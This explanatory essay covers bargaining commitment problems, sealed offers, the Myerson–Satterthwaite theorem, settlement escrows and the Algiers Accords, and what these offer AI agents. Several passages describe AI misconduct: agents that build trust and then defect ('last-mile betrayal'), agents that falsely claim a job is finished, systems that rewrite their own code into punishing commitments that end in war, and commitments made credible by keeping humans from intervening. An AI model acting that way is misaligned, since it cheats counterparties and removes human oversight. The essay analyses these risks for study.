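# Human institutions for simultaneous and conditional commitment, and what they offer bargaining between AI agents

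## Why does it matter who commits first?

Bargaining is how parties with partly opposed interests settle on a deal that they all prefer to no deal. A union and an employer bargain over wages, a buyer and a seller over a house, and two governments over prisoners. Usually many deals would suit both sides, but they disagree about which one to choose. Each side's fallback outcome is what it gets if they never agree. In the house sale, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. Neither side has reason to accept less than its fallback, so the two fallbacks limit the range of possible deals, but they don't determine which deal in that range the parties will reach.

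People have devised many procedures to deal with this, including sealed offers, escrow accounts, arbitration, staged prisoner exchanges and pledges that bind only if others sign. These procedures largely manage the order of moves. Depending on the bargain, the party that goes first may gain or lose nearly everything. Researchers who study AI agents have recently begun to examine the order of moves too, because software may be able to bind itself faster than any person or government can.

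### Gaining strength by giving up options

The modern theory starts with *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, which argued that a bargainer can gain by destroying some of its own options, since "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling had the idea as a graduate student, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he then saw it at work continually during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

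His main example is the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000 and the seller knows it, so the seller has no reason to believe him if he says his limit is $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. His limit really is $16,000 now, so a seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

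The bet is a commitment: a step that makes it impossible or damaging to change one's position later. It works only if the other side knows about it. Schelling pointed out that the seller might undo it by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Real commitments are messier. Union leaders stir up their members over a $2 wage until they would lose their jobs if they settled for less, and diplomats make public statements that their own voters will not let them take back.

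A conditional commitment binds a party only if others do or promise something specified, as when a buyer promises to pay if the goods arrive. The condition hardly matters for the house bet, but it matters a great deal once the parties have to perform what they agreed.

### The claiming problem

In a simple bargain, Ann and Ben have $10 to divide. Each names a demand, and if the demands add up to $10 or less, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

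Suppose Ann visibly binds herself to demanding $8. Ben gets $2 if he asks for $2, less if he asks for less, and nothing if he asks for more, so his best reply is $2. If Ben had bound himself to $8 first, he would have got $8 and Ann $2. Who gets the larger share depends on speed, not on need or merit. The claiming problem is that the party that visibly binds itself to a large demand first gets more, so both hurry to bind themselves.

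Rushing to commit first can leave both sides with nothing. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. When the parties bargain face to face, the first such offer wins and ends the bargaining. When they bargain by letter, the oath takes effect at signature, but the other side learns of it only on delivery. Both parties may therefore sign before either letter arrives, committing themselves to incompatible demands. If Ann and Ben have each signed for $8, their demands come to $16 and they get nothing.

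The two letters are an example of simultaneous commitment, in which each side commits without knowing the other's commitment. The two sides can commit at different times. A letter signed on Monday and one signed on Thursday count as simultaneous if the first is still in the post when the second is signed.

Binding can be worth the risk that the other side has bound too. Suppose that Ann and Ben get $5 each if neither binds, and that each must decide without knowing what the other has done. Let p be the chance that Ben has bound himself to $8. If Ann does the same, she gets $8 when he has not bound himself and nothing when he has, for an average of 8(1 − p) dollars. If she stays flexible, she gets $5 when he has not bound himself and $2 when he has, for an average of 5 − 3p dollars. Binding gives her the higher average whenever p is below 60 percent. If each binds with a probability of exactly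 60 percent, neither can do better by changing strategy. Both then bind 36 percent of the time, and each gets $3.20 on average, compared with the $5 each would get if neither bound.

Binding to $8 is in turn worse than a gamble that gives an 80 percent chance of binding to the full $10 and otherwise leaves the party flexible. Against a flexible opponent, the gamble yields $9 on average. Against an opponent already bound to more than half, binding to $8 guarantees incompatible demands, while the gamble leaves a one-in-five chance of taking whatever remains. If binding costs a little, the gamble also saves some of that cost. This reasoning rules out moderate commitments, so each party either binds to the full amount or stays flexible. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, studied this setting with commitments that cost little and never fail, and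 found that three outcomes remain. In two of them one party takes the whole surplus, and in the third conflict is highly likely.

That result assumes that the parties bargain only once, or at least that one split doesn't affect later bargaining. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two parties who bargain repeatedly, with the last successful division becoming the default for the next round. If they are patient and lose little by binding themselves, there are stable patterns of play in which both commit to half in almost every round. The paper proves only that such patterns exist, not that bargainers would find them. The result also depends on how firm the commitments are. In the model in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024), a party can still concede by accepting a loss, and bargainers who are familiar with each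 other agree immediately.

In laboratory experiments, people who can commit first demand less than the one-shot theory predicts. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which 288 students in Jena divided 12 euros in pairs, over sixteen rounds with a new partner each time. One member of the pair proposed a division and the other accepted or refused. Without a deal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so they were bargaining over the other 10. In one version, the responder could first publicly bind herself to a minimum share. A purely selfish responder should demand 10 euros, but the students mostly demanded about 6, and none demanded 10. In another version, both could bind themselves without seeing the other's choice. They converged on an even split, and by the last rounds almost every pair reached a deal, whereas responders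 in pairs that couldn't bind themselves were still refusing some proposals.

This is decent evidence that the power to commit need not wreck a bargain between people. It is less clear how widely the result applies, because the sum was small, everyone knew its size, and an equal split was an obvious solution, as it would not be in a bargain over a border or a patent. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the restraint. It is an open question whether software agents would have similar motives.

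### The delivery problem

After two parties agree on terms, each still has to carry them out. Suppose a good is worth 40 to its seller and 100 to its buyer, and they agree on a price of 70. If both perform, the seller gains 30 (70 − 40) and the buyer gains 30 (100 − 70). But either side could cheat. The table shows each party's gain or loss compared with no trade, with the seller's listed first.

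| | Buyer pays | Buyer keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller delivers** | 30, 30 | −40, 100 |
| **Seller keeps the good** | 70, −70 | 0, 0 |

If the seller delivers first and the buyer then keeps everything, the seller loses 40. If the buyer pays first and the seller keeps everything, the buyer loses 70. Whatever the other party does, each does better by keeping what it has, so a trade that would have created 60 in value does not happen. This is the delivery problem, in which neither party will perform its half of a bargain first because the other could then cheat it.

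Going first can be worthwhile if the other party is likely enough to be honest. A seller who delivers first stands to gain 30 or lose 40, so on average the seller comes out ahead only if the chance of an honest buyer is above about 57 percent. A buyer who pays first stands to gain 30 or lose 70, so the chance of an honest seller must be above 70 percent. Neither can safely assume those odds with a stranger.

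The table is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither cheated than if both did. Better information does not help, since both parties already know everything relevant. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that non-binding promises cannot produce cooperation here either. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), one player can solve the problem by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does. If the buyer can bind itself to pay 70 on delivery and nothing otherwise, the seller gains 30 by delivering and zero by not delivering. An unconditional commitment to pay would not help, because the seller could keep the good and still collect the 70.

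So the buyer would welcome a way to bind itself. Schelling noticed that lawyers count the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, because nobody lends to or contracts with a party they cannot sue. He also saw that a promise differs from the house bet in who can cancel it. The bet binds the buyer only if the seller cannot release the buyer from it, while a promise works even though the other party can waive it, because that party normally has no wish to.

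Where no court will enforce a promise, the parties can split the exchange into small steps. In Schelling's example, two donors each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does, and they take turns giving small amounts so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. If the good in the trade above comes in ten equal parcels, a seller who delivers first has 4 at stake at any moment instead of 40. The weak point is the end, when a party that cheats has no future instalments to lose. AI agents raise the same worry. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents that deal with other organisations' agents, lists an agent's false claim to have finished a job among the ways a deal can fail. It also lists "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many dealings and defects when the stakes are highest.

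### Haste in one, waiting in the other

Both problems arise in the same trade. The seller and the buyer must first agree on a price, and both prefer any price between 40 and 100 to no deal. The seller would like to bind itself to 95 before the buyer binds itself to 45. Once they have fixed the price, each would rather the other perform first. First-mover pressure is the common name for both the pull to bind oneself before the other side does and the refusal to hand something over before the other side does.

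The two problems create opposite incentives about who commits first, so a remedy for one rarely solves the other. Sealed offers, final-offer arbitration (in which an arbitrator must choose one side's last offer unchanged) and agreements to arbitrate made before any dispute all address the claiming problem. Escrow, prisoner exchanges and pledges that bind only if others join address the delivery problem. For example, an escrow agent can hold the 70 safely, but the parties need another way to agree on that price, such as sealed offers, which in turn don't make anyone ship the goods.

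Acting simultaneously also has a different effect in each case. If the good and the money change hands at the same instant, neither party is exposed and the delivery problem is solved. Simultaneous demands remove the advantage of going first, but Ann and Ben can still both write down $8. A procedure for simultaneous claims therefore needs a way to handle incompatible demands, and the choice of method matters a good deal.

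### Commitment races

The claiming problem takes a more extreme form in a commitment race, which Daniel Kokotajlo described in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Agents in such a race want to commit as early as possible, before they have thought much or learned much about one another, because whoever commits early shapes the choices of those who come later.

His argument concerns consequentialists, by which he narrowly means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their options arose. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to yield, and will yield to a credible threat, even one made purely to exploit it. Ben's reply of $2 is such a choice. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins.

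Here too, "first" refers to what each agent has learned about the other by the time it chooses, rather than to clock time. An agent that commits before learning about its rival cannot be swayed by the rival's commitments, but a rival that learns about the agent before committing can be swayed by the agent's. So each has a reason to commit while still ignorant, although both would do better if both learned more beforehand. In Kokotajlo's illustration, two AI systems each rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Both are respectable ideas of fairness, but they do not always agree, and when the systems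 meet years later they end up in all-out war.

Kokotajlo said he held his claims weakly and was not certain the problem was a big one, though a later note on the post describes it as one of the most important things to think about. Others reply that a sensible agent would refuse to reward such tactics. Even if the race is real, its severity for AI agents depends on two premises about what they can do.

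AI agents can bind themselves quickly and credibly. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to do this, and he invented the "cross my heart" culture, where those words are binding, for the sake of argument. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system that can edit itself might make a devastating commitment just by changing its code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can step in, which gives people a reason to hand the decision over to the machine. The same ability would help with the delivery problem, because it would let an agent make the buyer's conditional promise to pay. Agents with such powers were not yet widespread when that study appeared in February 2025.

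The other premise is that AI agents can model one another, by reading each other's code or running copies of each other. In theory, this lets one agent check that another's promise is genuine before relying on it. Theorists use the term "program equilibrium" in studying programs that condition their actions on each other's code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported that this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications. If it does, it will also affect the claiming problem, because commitments are simultaneous only while neither side knows the other's, and an agent that can predict its rival's demand knows it before the rival sends it.

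## How do sealed offers remove the advantage of speaking first?

Schelling's two letters crossed in the post by accident, and sealed offers arrange the same thing on purpose. Each side writes down its offer, seals it in an envelope and gives it to a neutral party, meaning a person, body or program that neither side controls. The offers are simultaneous even if the envelopes arrive days apart, as long as nobody opens the first before the second arrives. Ann's early demand for $8 would not have affected Ben if it had been in a sealed envelope.

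### From the deadline to the opening

Suppose a town wants a bridge repaired and puts the job out to sealed tender. It publishes a description of the work, the rule for choosing a winner and a deadline, say noon on 1 June. Each builder sends a price in a sealed envelope, often with a deposit that it forfeits if it wins and then refuses the job. A clerk writes the time of arrival on each envelope and drops it into a locked box. Until noon, a builder can withdraw or replace its bid. After noon, nobody can change a bid, and the clerk returns late envelopes unopened. Officials then open all the envelopes in one sitting, usually in front of the bidders, read out the prices and give the job to the cheapest bid that fits the description.

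Details vary from place to place, but most of these rules exist to stop anyone from bidding after learning the other prices. A builder who could file late might already have heard them, and one who could alter a bid after the opening would undercut the lowest by a dollar. If the clerk opened envelopes as they came in, he could tell a friend what price to beat. The deposit makes a secret bid a commitment, because without it a winner who had bid far below everyone else could walk away. All of this depends on an honest clerk, though cryptography can take over part of his work.

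Builders in a sealed tender still have reason to bid above their costs, because the winner is normally paid the price it bid. A builder whose costs are $80,000 therefore asks for more and has to guess how much it can add. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed paying the winner the second-lowest bid instead. A builder's own bid then affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid, so it does best to bid its true cost. This method needs several rivals on the same side of the market, so it doesn't work between one buyer and one seller, where there is no second bid to set the price.

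### One buyer, one seller, two envelopes

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied the two-party version. A seller with one object and a potential buyer each write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise, they don't trade.

In the standard example, the seller's cost c (the least it would accept) is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and so is the buyer's value v (the most it would pay). The two numbers are independent, and each party knows only its own. You can read 1 as $100.

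If both wrote down their true numbers, they would trade whenever there was anything to gain. But honesty isn't stable. Against an honest seller, a buyer with a value of $60 does best by bidding $40. The lower bid loses some deals, but most of those were worth little to the buyer, and all the others become cheaper. The seller has the mirror-image reason to ask for too much. These adjustments come to rest at an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own while the other stays put:

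- The buyer bids (2/3)v + 1/12.
- The seller asks (2/3)c + 1/4.

We can check the buyer's rule by taking the seller's as given, so that asking prices are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid b slightly, it gains deals with sellers asking just above b, each worth v − b. It also pays half of the increase on every deal it would have made anyway, those with sellers asking between 1/4 and b. The two effects balance when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, and solving for b gives the buyer's rule.

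The offers cross only when (2/3)v + 1/12 is at least (2/3)c + 1/4, which means v must exceed c by at least 1/4. A seller with a cost of $30 asks $45. A buyer with a value of $60 bids $48.33, and they trade at about $46.67. With the same seller, a buyer with a value of $50 bids only $41.67, so they don't trade, even though a deal would have gained them $20 in total.

The parties miss 7 out of every 16 worthwhile deals, but because these are the least valuable ones, they still get 84 percent of the maximum expected gain. A gap of size d between value and cost has probability density 1 − d, so the expected gain is the integral of d(1 − d) over the gaps at which they trade. This is 1/6 if they trade at every gap from 0 to 1, and 9/64 if they trade only at gaps of 1/4 or more.

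### Why no cleverer procedure recovers the lost deals

Changing the midpoint rule would not be enough to recover all the missing deals, as Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). Their theorem applies when each party privately knows its own number, the two numbers are independent, and each could fall anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's, so that a worthwhile deal may or may not exist. Under those conditions, no procedure can guarantee trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider puts in money or somebody takes part despite expecting to lose.

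This covers open haggling as well as sealed offers because of the revelation principle. For any bargaining game, a machine could ask both parties for their true numbers and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. If a party could gain by lying to the machine, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so the strategies would not have been an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to examine procedures in which both parties report honestly.

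Getting both sides to report honestly is expensive. One way is to charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither can improve its own price by lying. But if the cost is $30 and the value is $60, the buyer pays $30, the seller receives $60, and someone else has to supply the remaining $30. In the standard example, the smallest subsidy that works averages 1/6, which is as much as the entire average gain from trade.

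This result is fairly favourable to sealed offers, because Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no unsubsidised procedure beats the total gain of 9/64 that two envelopes achieve in the standard example. If the neutral party is a broker who seeks profit and controls the only channel between buyer and seller, the broker earns most by allowing trade only when the gap is at least 1/2. This cuts the total gain to 1/12, half of the maximum.

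The theorem doesn't cover some cases that matter in practice. Suppose the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either nothing or $3, with even odds. The rule "sell at $2 if both are willing" then completes every worthwhile deal without a subsidy. It also matters when the parties sign up. As Myerson and Satterthwaite recount, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found fully efficient procedures that need no subsidy, but a party that knows its own cost or value may expect to lose by joining one. Joining could still be worthwhile for a party that signs up before learning that number.

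Economists still treat the theorem as basic. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) cites it as the seminal demonstration that private information hinders mutually beneficial deals. The proof does not assume that the bargainers are human, so two programs with private valuations face the same limit. That conclusion may not hold for programs that can compute each other's offers.

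### How people bid

The linear rules are one equilibrium among many. Both parties could, for example, offer $50 whenever that price suits them and otherwise name a figure that nobody would accept. Neither could do better by changing strategy alone, and the average gain from trade would be 1/8, a little less than the 9/64 under the linear rules. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) proved in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* that many equilibria exist for a whole class of beliefs about the other side, and that for most beliefs they are inefficient. The standard example, with its evenly spread values, probably makes sealed offers look better than they usually are.

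Even so, people's bids tend to come close to the linear rules. In the eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large part of the available gains, and their bids roughly followed the linear pattern. In *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), subjects bargained for 50 rounds, and their behavior fit Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution well.

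Many real bargains happen only once, so the parties don't get fifty rounds of practice. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) models newcomers who think only a step or two ahead. If each party assumes that the other's price is a random number, both pad their offers too much. In the standard example, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, and so lose half of the possible gain. Bidders who reason one step further expect this padding and become too cautious, but a pair of them does better than equilibrium bidders. How well sealed offers work therefore depends on what the bidders believe about each other.

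People also pad their offers when padding can't earn them more. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, had forty students bargain by sealed offer for fifty rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each time. The experimenters paid a bonus that made honesty the best policy. If a pair reached a deal, the buyer earned the item's value minus the seller's offer, and the seller earned the buyer's offer minus the item's cost, so a student's own offer decided only whether there was a deal. People had padded their offers in an earlier experiment with the same bonus, perhaps because they had not understood the payoffs. Parco and Murphy rewrote the instructions to explain the payoffs explicitly, but the students still padded their offers.

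### Settlement escrows

Proposing a settlement first can be a handicap in a lawsuit, because the party that does so reveals information and gets none in return. Lawyers often refuse to go first for fear of making their case look weak.

*Settlement Escrows* (Miller and Gertner, 1994) proposed a remedy. In a settlement escrow, a neutral party such as the clerk of the court receives secret settlement offers from both sides. If the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff demands, the case settles at the midpoint. Otherwise, the neutral party announces only that there is no settlement, without revealing the figures or whether anyone made an offer. The crossing rule is the same as Chatterjee and Samuelson's, but the escrow supplements ordinary bargaining, so the parties can keep negotiating while it runs and after it fails.

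Secrecy matters more in settling a lawsuit than in selling a house, because a plaintiff who reveals a weak case lowers the amount the defendant would pay to settle. By contrast, a worker who admits to having no other job offer is still worth as much to the employer.

Miller and Gertner's model shows how the escrow helps. A defendant is certain to lose but does not know the damages, which could be anything from $100,000 to $200,000. The plaintiff knows them. The plaintiff may make an open demand, and if it fails, each side spends $5,000. The defendant then makes a last offer, and if that fails too, each side spends another $10,000 on a trial. (These figures are only an illustration, chosen to fit the model's formulas.)

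Suppose that plaintiffs with damages of up to $120,000 openly demanded $125,000. The defendant would learn from the demand that the claim was small, refuse it, and offer $110,000 in the last round, which all of these plaintiffs would accept. Including the $5,000 already spent, the defendant would pay $115,000 instead of $125,000. The plaintiffs would not demand less than $125,000, because by keeping quiet they could pass for plaintiffs with larger claims, receive a last offer of $130,000, and have $125,000 left after costs. Nobody makes an open demand, because none would be acceptable to both sides.

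With the escrow added, the defendant and the plaintiffs with damages of up to $120,000 all submit $125,000 in the equilibrium with the most settlement. The defendant could stay out, hoping to exploit a weak plaintiff later, but would not know which plaintiffs were weak. The defendant learns that only when the offers cross, which settles the case.

| | Without escrow | With escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Settle in the escrow | – | 20% |
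| Defendant's last offer | $110,000 | $130,000 |
| Settle at the last offer | 20% | 20% |
| Go to trial | 80% | 60% |
| Average legal costs per side | $13,000 | $10,000 |

The second row of the table also shows that the escrow still reveals whether the offers crossed. When they don't, the defendant reasons that a plaintiff with a small claim would have settled, so this one must have a larger claim, and raises its final offer from $110,000 to $130,000. That gives plaintiffs some reason to hold out. Miller and Gertner admit that the escrow only reduces such inferences, and they say that whether the reduction is large enough to matter is an empirical question. The escrow gives the most protection against an opponent who never expected to settle in it, because that opponent learns nothing from the failure.

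Miller and Gertner also point out several ways the escrow could go unused. It is an equilibrium for neither side to submit an offer, because neither has a reason to submit one if it expects the other not to. If the parties know they will get a second try, they can pad their first offers and save the reasonable ones for later. Miller and Gertner therefore favour a single attempt, unless the parties learn something new in between, for instance when they exchange evidence before trial. And since the escrow is most useful to people with weak cases, anyone who suggests it appears to have one. They propose that courts provide it automatically, which would not force anyone to settle because a plaintiff can always demand an absurd sum.

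This kind of escrow compares numbers, so it suits an injury claim much better than a labour contract with forty clauses. The parties could submit a separate price for each of several draft agreements, but Miller and Gertner thought the method was a poor fit for labour disputes until only one or two points remained unsettled.

### Laboratory results and online bidding

Babcock and Landeo (2004), in *Settlement escrows*, tested the model in a laboratory bargaining game. They compared pretrial bargaining with and without an escrow, and also varied the subjects' uncertainty. Where one side had private information, significantly more pairs settled with the escrow, and they settled for a higher percentage of the true damages. Ring (2012), in *A New System for Managing and Resolving Monetary Claims*, reports that 69 percent settled with the escrow and 49 percent without it. He also reports that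 early settlements were more than twice as common with the escrow and that litigation costs were 37 percent lower. Ring is a lawyer and a principal of Fair Outcomes, a company that offers an online version of the escrow, so he has a commercial interest in these results.

The explanation behind the escrow has some independent support. In the experiment reported in *Why Wait to Settle?*, private information lengthened the average time to settlement by as much as 90 percent in some treatments. Laboratories are well suited to testing this because researchers may see how real cases end but rarely see the negotiations (Landeo 2014, *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*). But the experimenter gives laboratory subjects the range of damages and the legal costs, while real litigants have to work these out and may get them badly wrong.

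In online blind bidding, software does the clerk's job. Each side enters a figure, and the program compares the two without showing either side the other's. Ring describes a variant that one party can open without the other's consent, by entering a binding proposal and a deadline of perhaps thirty days. The other party can then secretly enter and revise figures until the deadline. If one of those figures meets the hidden proposal, the case settles at the proposal rather than at the midpoint. If none does, either party can obtain an affidavit that confirms its own figure and states that the other side lost a chance to settle for it.

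Since the second party's figure has no effect on the price, that party gains nothing by padding it. This is Vickrey's idea, but it protects only one side, because the opening party still sets the price and has a reason to shade it. In the standard example, a buyer who opened would propose half of its value, and the expected gain would be 1/8, below the 9/64 from two ordinary envelopes. Ring replies that lawsuits are different, because experienced lawyers on both sides often privately agree on the sensible range from the start and delay only because each is posturing. A lawyer in that position would not want to explain to a client, affidavit in hand, why they had turned down a sensible figure. Ring may well be right, but there is little independent evidence on how often blind-bidding services settle real claims, or on whether those claims would have settled anyway.

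### When the offers miss

Sealing offers does not help parties who sincerely disagree about what will happen if they don't settle. Suppose a plaintiff expects to win $180,000 at trial, the defendant expects to pay $130,000, and a trial would cost each of them $15,000. The plaintiff will not take less than $165,000 and the defendant will not pay more than $145,000, so even honest offers will not cross. Such disagreements are common. Landeo reviews experiments in which litigants read ambiguous facts in their own favour, and this bias generally persisted despite experience and attempts to correct it.

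Sealing the demands in envelopes also doesn't settle who should get what, or help Ann and Ben choose the same split of the $10. Any pair of demands that adds up to $10 is an equilibrium, whether it is $5 each or $8 and $2. Demands of $10 each are also an equilibrium, because neither person can gain by asking for less when the other has asked for everything.

People often make compatible sealed offers by looking for an obvious number. Ring imagines a claim that pays $10,000 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the two sides must submit sealed offers without talking, $5,000 stands out. But if each side finds a different number obvious, like Kokotajlo's two AI systems with their rival definitions of fairness, the offers can be incompatible, and secrecy can then prevent a deal. In open bargaining, Ben would have seen Ann's demand for $8 and settled for $2, which is unfair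 but better than nothing. With sealed demands, he learns what she demanded only after he has committed to his own demand.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a miss. When a settlement escrow fails, the parties return to ordinary bargaining and have lost very little, so they may not take the first attempt seriously. In the $10 game they lose everything, which gives them a strong reason to be reasonable but also punishes them heavily for guessing wrong.

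## How does escrow let parties trade without trusting each other?

Sealed offers can settle a price, but they don't make anyone pay it. In the earlier example, a good is worth 40 to its seller and 100 to its buyer, and the two have now agreed on a price of 70. Neither wants to go first, because the other could then keep both the good and the money. Escrow deals with this by having a neutral party hold the money, out of reach of both, and release it when stated conditions are met.

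### An ordinary trade

The buyer first sends the 70 to the holder, which can be a bank, a lawyer or a computer program. The holder confirms to the seller that the money has arrived, and the seller ships the good. Once the buyer has received it, the holder pays the seller. If the good has not arrived by an agreed date, the holder returns the 70 to the buyer.

Under escrow, a seller who keeps the good doesn't get the buyer's money, so keeping it gains the seller nothing, while delivering it gains 30. The buyer knows this and can expect to gain 30 by depositing the money. If the seller cheats anyway, the buyer gets the 70 back and loses only time. The deposit has the same effect as a promise to pay 70 on delivery and nothing otherwise, even where no court would enforce such a promise.

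Only one party has to deposit its side of the bargain with the escrow holder. Once the buyer has deposited the payment, the seller can ship straight to the buyer, because the buyer no longer controls the money. But to rule out a loss for the seller, the deposit must be at least what the goods are worth to the seller. Suppose they are worth 40 to the seller and the price is 70. If the buyer deposited 30 and promised the other 40 later, a seller who delivered and never received the rest would be 10 worse off than with no trade.

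The parties still have to trust the holder. A seller who delivers needs the holder to be at least 57 percent likely to pay, the same likelihood the seller would need from the buyer in a trade without escrow. It is much easier to trust a bank to meet that threshold if it runs thousands of such accounts and would lose its business by stealing from one.

An escrow therefore needs:

- A holder that neither side controls. If the holder takes orders from the buyer, the seller might as well have trusted the buyer.
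- A condition that someone can verify. If the holder pays only when the buyer reports being satisfied, the buyer can keep the good and stay silent. If the holder pays on sight of a shipping receipt, the seller can ship a box of bricks.
- A rule for what happens if the condition is not met. Usually the holder returns the deposit, which puts both sides back at their fallback outcomes.

Suppose the contract leaves out the last rule and provides only that the holder will release the money when both parties sign. After delivery, the buyer refuses to sign unless the seller accepts 35 and lets the buyer take back the other 35. The seller no longer has the good and would rather have 35 than nothing. The seller can also refuse to sign, so it isn't clear who will give way, but they are now haggling over money they had already agreed belonged to the seller. The delivery problem has turned back into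 a claiming problem. Some schemes discourage such deadlocks by taking a deposit from each side.

### The Algiers Accords

Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and ten days later the United States froze Iran's assets. In January 1981 Iran still held 52 Americans and the United States still held billions of dollars of Iranian money. Each side wanted what the other held, but neither would go first.

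Algeria acted as intermediary and announced the terms on 19 January in its *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981). Iran and the United States would choose a central bank acceptable to both. The United States would transfer to that bank Iran's gold and other assets at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, along with Iranian deposits and securities in the foreign branches of American banks. The bank would hold them in an account in the name of Algeria's central bank, so neither government could give orders about it.

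When Algeria's government certified that all 52 Americans had safely left Iran, Algeria's central bank would order the immediate transfer of everything in the account. Until then, either side could withdraw from the deal on 72 hours' notice. This gives four possible outcomes:

| What happens | Where the assets go |
|---|---|
| Algeria certifies the departure, and neither side has given notice | Iran |
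| The United States gives notice, and Algeria certifies the departure within 72 hours | Iran |
| The United States gives notice, and 72 hours pass without a certificate | United States |
| Iran gives notice before any certificate | United States |

"Iran" in the table is a slight simplification, because separate undertakings directed much of the money to banks that had lent to Iran.

The rule in the second row, which required 72 hours' notice before a withdrawal took effect, protected Iran. If the United States could have withdrawn immediately, it could have waited until the plane carrying the hostages was in the air, cancelled before Algeria issued its certificate, and ended up with both the hostages and the money. The 72-hour rule removed that option, because Iran would still get the money if the hostages left during the notice period. After an American notice, Iran would have had three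 days to release the hostages for the money, or else keep them and see the money go back.

The right to withdraw also protected the United States. The Declaration set no date by which the hostages had to leave, so without that right Iran could have kept them indefinitely while the assets sat in Algeria's account. Iran had no grace period after its own notice, but it didn't need one because it decided whether the hostages left.

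Iran's protection had one gap, because the money was released only when Algeria certified the hostages' departure. If the hostages had left in the seventy-first hour of an American notice and Algeria had certified this in the seventy-third, the assets would have gone back to the United States under the terms as written. Iran was therefore relying on Algeria to be prompt as well as honest. The condition at least left little room for argument, since it depended on whether 52 people had left the country.

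Keeping the money out of both sides' control also meant protecting it from the courts. Americans with claims against Iran had obtained court orders against its assets, and another might have stopped the transfer. *Executive Order No. 12276* (1981) therefore authorised the Treasury to compel the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to take part. It also shielded anyone who complied in good faith from liability, and instructed the Attorney General to seek to intervene in lawsuits arising from the order.

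The two governments took similar care over a later account, which secured payment of awards by the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. They chose the Dutch central bank to manage the bank that would hold it. Under an exchange of notes between the American and Dutch governments, *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (Tractatenblad, 1981), creditors could not seize the funds in either country, and the holding bank could not invest them in the United States or Iran.

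The hostage escrow covered only part of what the United States had promised. The United States had also agreed to lift trade sanctions and drop its case at the International Court of Justice, both after the hostages had left, and to stay out of Iran's internal affairs in future. Iranian deposits in American banks within the United States could take up to six months to transfer. Iran therefore exchanged its hostages for a large immediate sum and a list of promises. Either side could take a dispute about those promises to the tribunal, but a promise of non-intervention could not be placed in escrow.

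The hostages flew out on 20 January 1981, the day after the announcement, and the money in escrow was on its way the same day. Ronald Reagan also became president that day, and Iran may have wanted to finish before he took office, so we can't attribute the timing to the escrow alone. The escrow does explain how two hostile governments could carry out the exchange without either having to trust the other.

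### The Qatar accounts

In 2023 the United States and Iran made another deal involving prisoners and frozen money, but this time Iran couldn't get the money. Each side freed five prisoners, and about $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue moved from banks in South Korea to special accounts supervised by Qatar's central bank, as The New Arab recounts in *The story of Iran's $6 billion frozen in Qatar, explained amid uncertainty*. Iran was supposed to be able to spend it on humanitarian goods. A few weeks later, after Hamas attacked Israel, the United States and Qatar reportedly agreed to deny Iran access for the time being.

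The money was still in Qatari banks under US restrictions nearly three years later, according to Qatari spokesman Majed Al Ansari, who described Qatar as only the custodian (Dunya News, *Qatar denies transfer of Iran's $6 billion funds to Tehran*, 1 July 2026).

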